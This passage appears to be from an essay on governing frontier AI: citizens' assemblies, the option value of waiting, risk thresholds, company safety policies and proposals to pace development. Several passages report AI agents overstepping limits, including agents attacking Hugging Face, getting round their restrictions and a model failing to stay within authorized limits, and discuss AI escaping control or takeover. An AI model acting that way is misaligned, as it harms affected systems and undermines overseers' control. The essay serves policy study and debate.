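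A more serious worry is that whoever briefs the members steers them. At Harvard, about an hour with one speaker raised most newcomers' estimates, even though the other person on stage argued back. In Frazier's plan, AI experts in government and industry would write the council's training materials, so the companies would help teach the people who judge their drafts.

Organizers usually guard against biased briefings by letting opposing sides choose witnesses and by publishing all the material. A stronger safeguard would be to hold several assemblies at once with different briefing teams. If five groups of 100 people reach similar conclusions after hearing from different experts, the briefings probably did not determine the result. If the groups disagree, the public learns that the answer depends on who briefs the participants. The extra cost would be tiny compared with what is at stake.

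AI facilitators are also biased. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the values of 25 frontier models with answers to the World Values Survey from 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any country in the survey. If such models summarized millions of interviews into a constitution, the summary might therefore skew the public's views towards those of the models. Landemore would break the results down by region and have people check the drafts in her plan's later stages, but if time ran out after the first stage, nobody would have checked them.

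### Speed and power

An assembly takes longer than a poll, but it is rarely the slowest part of a decision. Ireland's citizens' assembly finished its work on abortion in about five months, and the committee, the referendum campaign and the new law took another 20 months. Europe's rules for general-purpose models took more than five years to become enforceable, so a few months of deliberation would have added relatively little time.

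When an AI system escapes its developer's control, officials may have only hours to respond. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that citizens should not diagnose technical incidents, because this requires speed, expertise and sometimes secret information. They could instead set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether officials kept within them. This division seems sensible because people's views on how much risk is tolerable change more slowly than the technology. For example, an assembly could decide before an emergency whether officials may shut down a company's data centre and for how long, so that officials could act within a day.

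The objection about power is the hardest to answer. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). The two governments would not slow down for the head of a frontier developer, so they have little reason to do so for a citizens' assembly of 100 people. Landemore replies that a norm gives a coalition something definite to organize around, even if no court enforces it. But she concedes that many signatories of her model, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, violate it daily.

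Some scholars doubt that resembling the public is enough to give an assembly political weight. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* calls this resemblance "descriptive representation", the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's term. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A trade union or a party can punish a government that breaks a promise, but an assembly disbands when its work is done. The Irish assembly did not need lasting power of its own, because politicians who ignored it would have faced voters who cared about abortion.

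DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, doubts that a global one is the right place to start and argues for local and regional ones. A city council can promise in advance to follow its residents' decision about AI in schools or a new data centre, and can keep that promise, but it can't control how fast a frontier developer trains its next model. For an assembly's decision on that question to take effect, a national legislature would have to commit itself before the assembly met, for instance by promising a vote or a referendum on the recommendation by a fixed date. Even then, the result would bind only the developers within that country's reach.

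## Thresholds and staged decisions in place of a full calculation

A legislature that promised to act on an assembly's recommendation would still have to choose the question, and it might never need to ask whether transformative AI is worth building. A drug company tests a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then thousands, and the FDA can stop the work at any stage if the evidence doesn't justify the next one. Society could treat AI the same way, taking small, reversible steps and deciding only about the next one. If that works, it matters much less whether any institution could calculate the total costs and benefits.

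### What waiting is worth

Option value is what is gained by delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new AI system is safe with probability 0.9 and dangerous with probability 0.1. Launching a safe system gains 100 and launching a dangerous one loses 2,000. If society launches now, it expects

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

It should therefore not launch. But suppose it can wait, at a cost of 5, for a test that always reveals whether the system is dangerous. It then launches only if the system is safe, and expects

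0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

Never launching is worth 0, so the option of waiting for the test is worth 85. If the test misses half of the dangerous systems, and society launches whatever passes, the result is

0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 − 5 = −15

This is worse than never launching, because a system that passes the weaker test still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, which is too high to justify a launch on these figures. A sensible planner would refuse to launch whatever the test result, so waiting would lose 5 for no benefit. Waiting for the test is better than never launching only if it catches more than 57.5% of dangerous systems.

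| What society does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Launches now | −110 |
| Never launches | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect test | 85 |
| Waits for a test that misses half of the dangerous systems | −15 |
| Waits for two such tests with unrelated blind spots | 30 |
| Waits for two such tests with the same blind spots | −20 |

The case for waiting therefore depends on what people learn in the meantime, whereas the precautionary principle favours caution even if they learn nothing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a similar reason for changing his mind about slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. In his view, they can learn much from current models, so the same delay would be more useful now. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause briefly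 also assumes that researchers learn most from the AGI system itself.

Rivals reduce the value of waiting, but usually not enough to justify launching at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival launches an equally useful and equally dangerous system while society waits for the perfect test. Waiting is then worth −15 instead of 85, but launching now is still worth −110. Launching now is better only if the rival is more than 97.5% likely to launch. A company may prefer to launch now even at a lower probability, because it loses customers if the rival launches first.

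Staged decisions also require reversible steps. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that training produces) have been published or stolen.

### The judgement inside a number

A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. An if-then commitment specifies what to do when such a level is reached. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that governments use such triggers under great uncertainty. Certain abilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse should automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension.

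People can agree on a threshold without agreeing on how likely AI is to reach it. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help make a biological weapon expects to lose nothing by accepting strict rules for any model that can. Agreement is also easier before anyone knows which company will reach the threshold first.

Many governments have used computing power as the trigger for regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that abilities and risks would be more direct measures, but people often discover what a model can do only after training or even release. The paper proposes rules that tighten in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment and eventually need approval, as companies do for rocket launches. Companies that refused to comply would not be allowed to build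 up large stocks of advanced chips.

Whoever sets a threshold still has to weigh costs against benefits, although the finished rule may not show it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, gives an unusually explicit figure. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a government might require companies to "incur less than 1% existential risk per month". By Jones's arithmetic, a 1% risk of death costs each person $100,000. An official who used cost-benefit analysis to defend that limit would have to argue that another month of AI development was worth that much to each person, or that a stricter limit would not work.

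A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk people bear. At 1% a month, the total reaches 4.9% after five months, which is the highest acceptable risk for faster growth alone in Jones's richer model. After 18 months it is 16.5%. That is far below the 75% in the group's worked example, so the limit could still be a great improvement. But if the dangerous period lasted 69 months, as it does under the slower common rule in Gan's model, companies that stayed just under the limit throughout would impose a total risk of 50%. Society could approve each month's risk separately and end up accepting a total that it would have refused if it had considered the whole period at once.

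Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% only as an example. They also warn that such a rule is more vulnerable than simpler ones to a malicious or incompetent government, because assessing risk is subjective. Officials would still have to estimate the risk, which thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Two companies under pressure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 contained the best-known if-then commitment in the industry. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that the company pledged never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy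 promises public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It also separates what Anthropic recommends to the industry from what it can do alone, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

With the example's figures, Kaplan's reason holds for society only if a rival is almost certain to launch something equally dangerous. He may have believed that. But rivals were already racing in 2023, so the pledge was always likely to face this test. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's defence of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a commitment it could not back out of.

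In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the old policy with stronger safeguards at Anthropic and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. The old policy also produced no agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. That is a serious failure for a policy based on thresholds, because a company can't act on a threshold if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it.

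The company can also change the level. By July 2026 its policy had reached version 3.4, four numbered revisions after the February version. Frequent revision may be sensible when the evidence changes quickly, but outsiders can't rely on a limit that the company can rewrite every few weeks.

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after agents got round their restrictions in further incidents, it announced a wider pause and said it would resume only once confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

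These pauses show that a frontier developer can halt valuable work at short notice, even in a race. They are weaker evidence that thresholds work, because OpenAI was mostly reacting to things that had already gone wrong. On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, a threshold it had fixed in advance. Two days later it began offering the model to selected customers, while limiting the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The restrictions may have been enough, but a company that chooses both the threshold and the response doesn't have to stop even when a model reaches its highest danger level.

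### Proposals to pace the frontier

Pacing means controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability, without necessarily stopping them. According to Quartz, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause AI development together. It argued that the world would benefit from having this option. This is an argument from option value, because a society that creates the mechanism before it needs it can decide later whether to use it.

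Employees of frontier developers made a similar request in an open letter in July. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development, but left open when anyone should use those tools to slow down. That probably made the letter easier to sign. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, and the company endorsed it.

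Lifland and colleagues replied in August with four options for the United States. They would start with the simplest, move on to either the second or the third, and adopt the fourth once the government was ready.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Whether the company is still developing stronger models |
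| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research | How the company uses its chips |
| Older models only | Models may help with AI research only nine months after their training ends | Which models do the research |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk a month | The probability of a catastrophe |

The first three rules are easier to check but only loosely related to the danger. A company could obey the third rule with a nine-month-old model that was dangerous, or break it with a new model that was safe. The second rule requires companies to publish nearly everything produced with the 25%, which avoids a dispute about which research counts as safety work. Few companies would use that share to improve their products if rivals could read the results.

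Fixed rules of this kind may be less of a disadvantage than they seem. Gan compared constant shares chosen before anyone knew how safety research works to shares chosen afterwards. In the rules he tested, committing early did almost as well, unless safety research also made AI more capable. So a legislature might not have to keep adjusting the shares as evidence came in, though this result comes from a model that assumes the risks.

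Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose pacing with little preparation. They also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less advanced research to steal. This partly answers the objection about China, but a Chinese company that relied less on American work would still catch up. The plan took less than a week to develop, and its designers call it tentative.

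In November two of them worked out one part in more detail. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable system.

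In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every pacing rule depends on verified disclosure of how companies use their computing power, including rules that never mention computing power. For example, a company that had promised not to use a new model for research could do so anyway on unmonitored chips. Disclosure seems a good place to start because the same argument applies to waiting periods and promises of a shared slowdown, and because it requires no agreement about how dangerous AI is.

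Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because they can verify the later promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

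### What companies had done by early December

By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly. Another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that developers are not giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

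Even so, this improves on the arrangements in July, when outsiders got access to OpenAI's records only after an attack. An evaluator inside a company can notice a dangerous system before release. The company still chooses its evaluators, though, and they can report a broken promise but cannot stop the work.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a law based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

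- Developers would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency or licensed auditors would test models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
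- The authorities could stop a model that reached a given level of ability without safeguards to match.

This law would put the state in charge of the threshold, which the company's own policy had left to the company. An agency would have to decide what "unacceptable" means, and its officials would make much the same judgement as in a full calculation, though about one model at a time and with better evidence.

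Anthropic also announced that it would delay the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if its safeguards were not ready. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said that this waiting period could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to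 put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

In February the company argued that stopping alone would help nobody, yet in November it delayed a model without requiring its rivals to do the same. It evidently finds a short delay acceptable, but this is weak evidence of whether it would accept a long one.

The software blog Tech Trenches doubts, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, that outsiders can learn much from the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October. Meanwhile, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blog accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff might be able to confirm the dates, which would answer part of the objection.

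Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes that AI would need six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of ability, so 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from the law would add 12 to 18 months, and the nine months suggested by Lifland and colleagues would add four and a half years. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. The legal version would therefore provide roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, but Anthropic's own version would provide far less.

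No law requires any of this yet, and Trump could veto one. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests looking for conditions that both parties already support. For example, Congress might forbid companies from training more powerful models until they can protect their existing ones from theft by the Chinese government. Such a law would be an if-then rule with a penalty, and members who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction could still vote for it.

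### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that pacing solves the wrong problem. In "AI as Normal Technology" they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. Inventions can come quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people, organizations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. If AI spreads the same way, most of its dangers will appear gradually, and the regulators of hospitals, banks and cars will have time to respond.

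The two authors recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Better defences against cyberattacks would be useful no matter who attacked. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and make society depend on those developers never making a mistake.

The record of 2026 supports part of their view. Xavier's survey of research on government offices finds that adopting AI takes new routines, structures and working cultures, and that projects often fail when they conflict with established procedures and legal duties. The attack on Hugging Face also did not become a catastrophe. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Investigators worked out what had happened, and companies changed their practices, much as airlines do after an accident.

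The view fits frontier developers less well. They adopt their own models without waiting for customers or regulators, and can use them to build better ones. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly for this reason. He has an interest in saying so, but less committed observers partly agree. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they think it is less clear how much this will speed up improvements in AI's abilities or whether it will create severe risks. If it does speed up those improvements, slow adoption in hospitals and offices will not prevent that.

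Learning from accidents also works only while the accidents are small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can check that forecast before 2027. Ordinary regulation may be enough for some time if he is wrong, but regulators would have at most a year to prepare if he is right. Europe's rules for general-purpose models took more than five years.

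Fist and his colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, look for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. Their list includes better information for the government, stronger defences against disruption, and technology that would let rival countries verify an agreement. They would also set thresholds now for dangerous automation of AI research, and encourage companies to move resources to safer work if AI crosses them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since it mostly prepares for a slowdown without imposing one. Fist and his colleagues are unsure that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks, so they leave the hardest decision until AI reaches the threshold.
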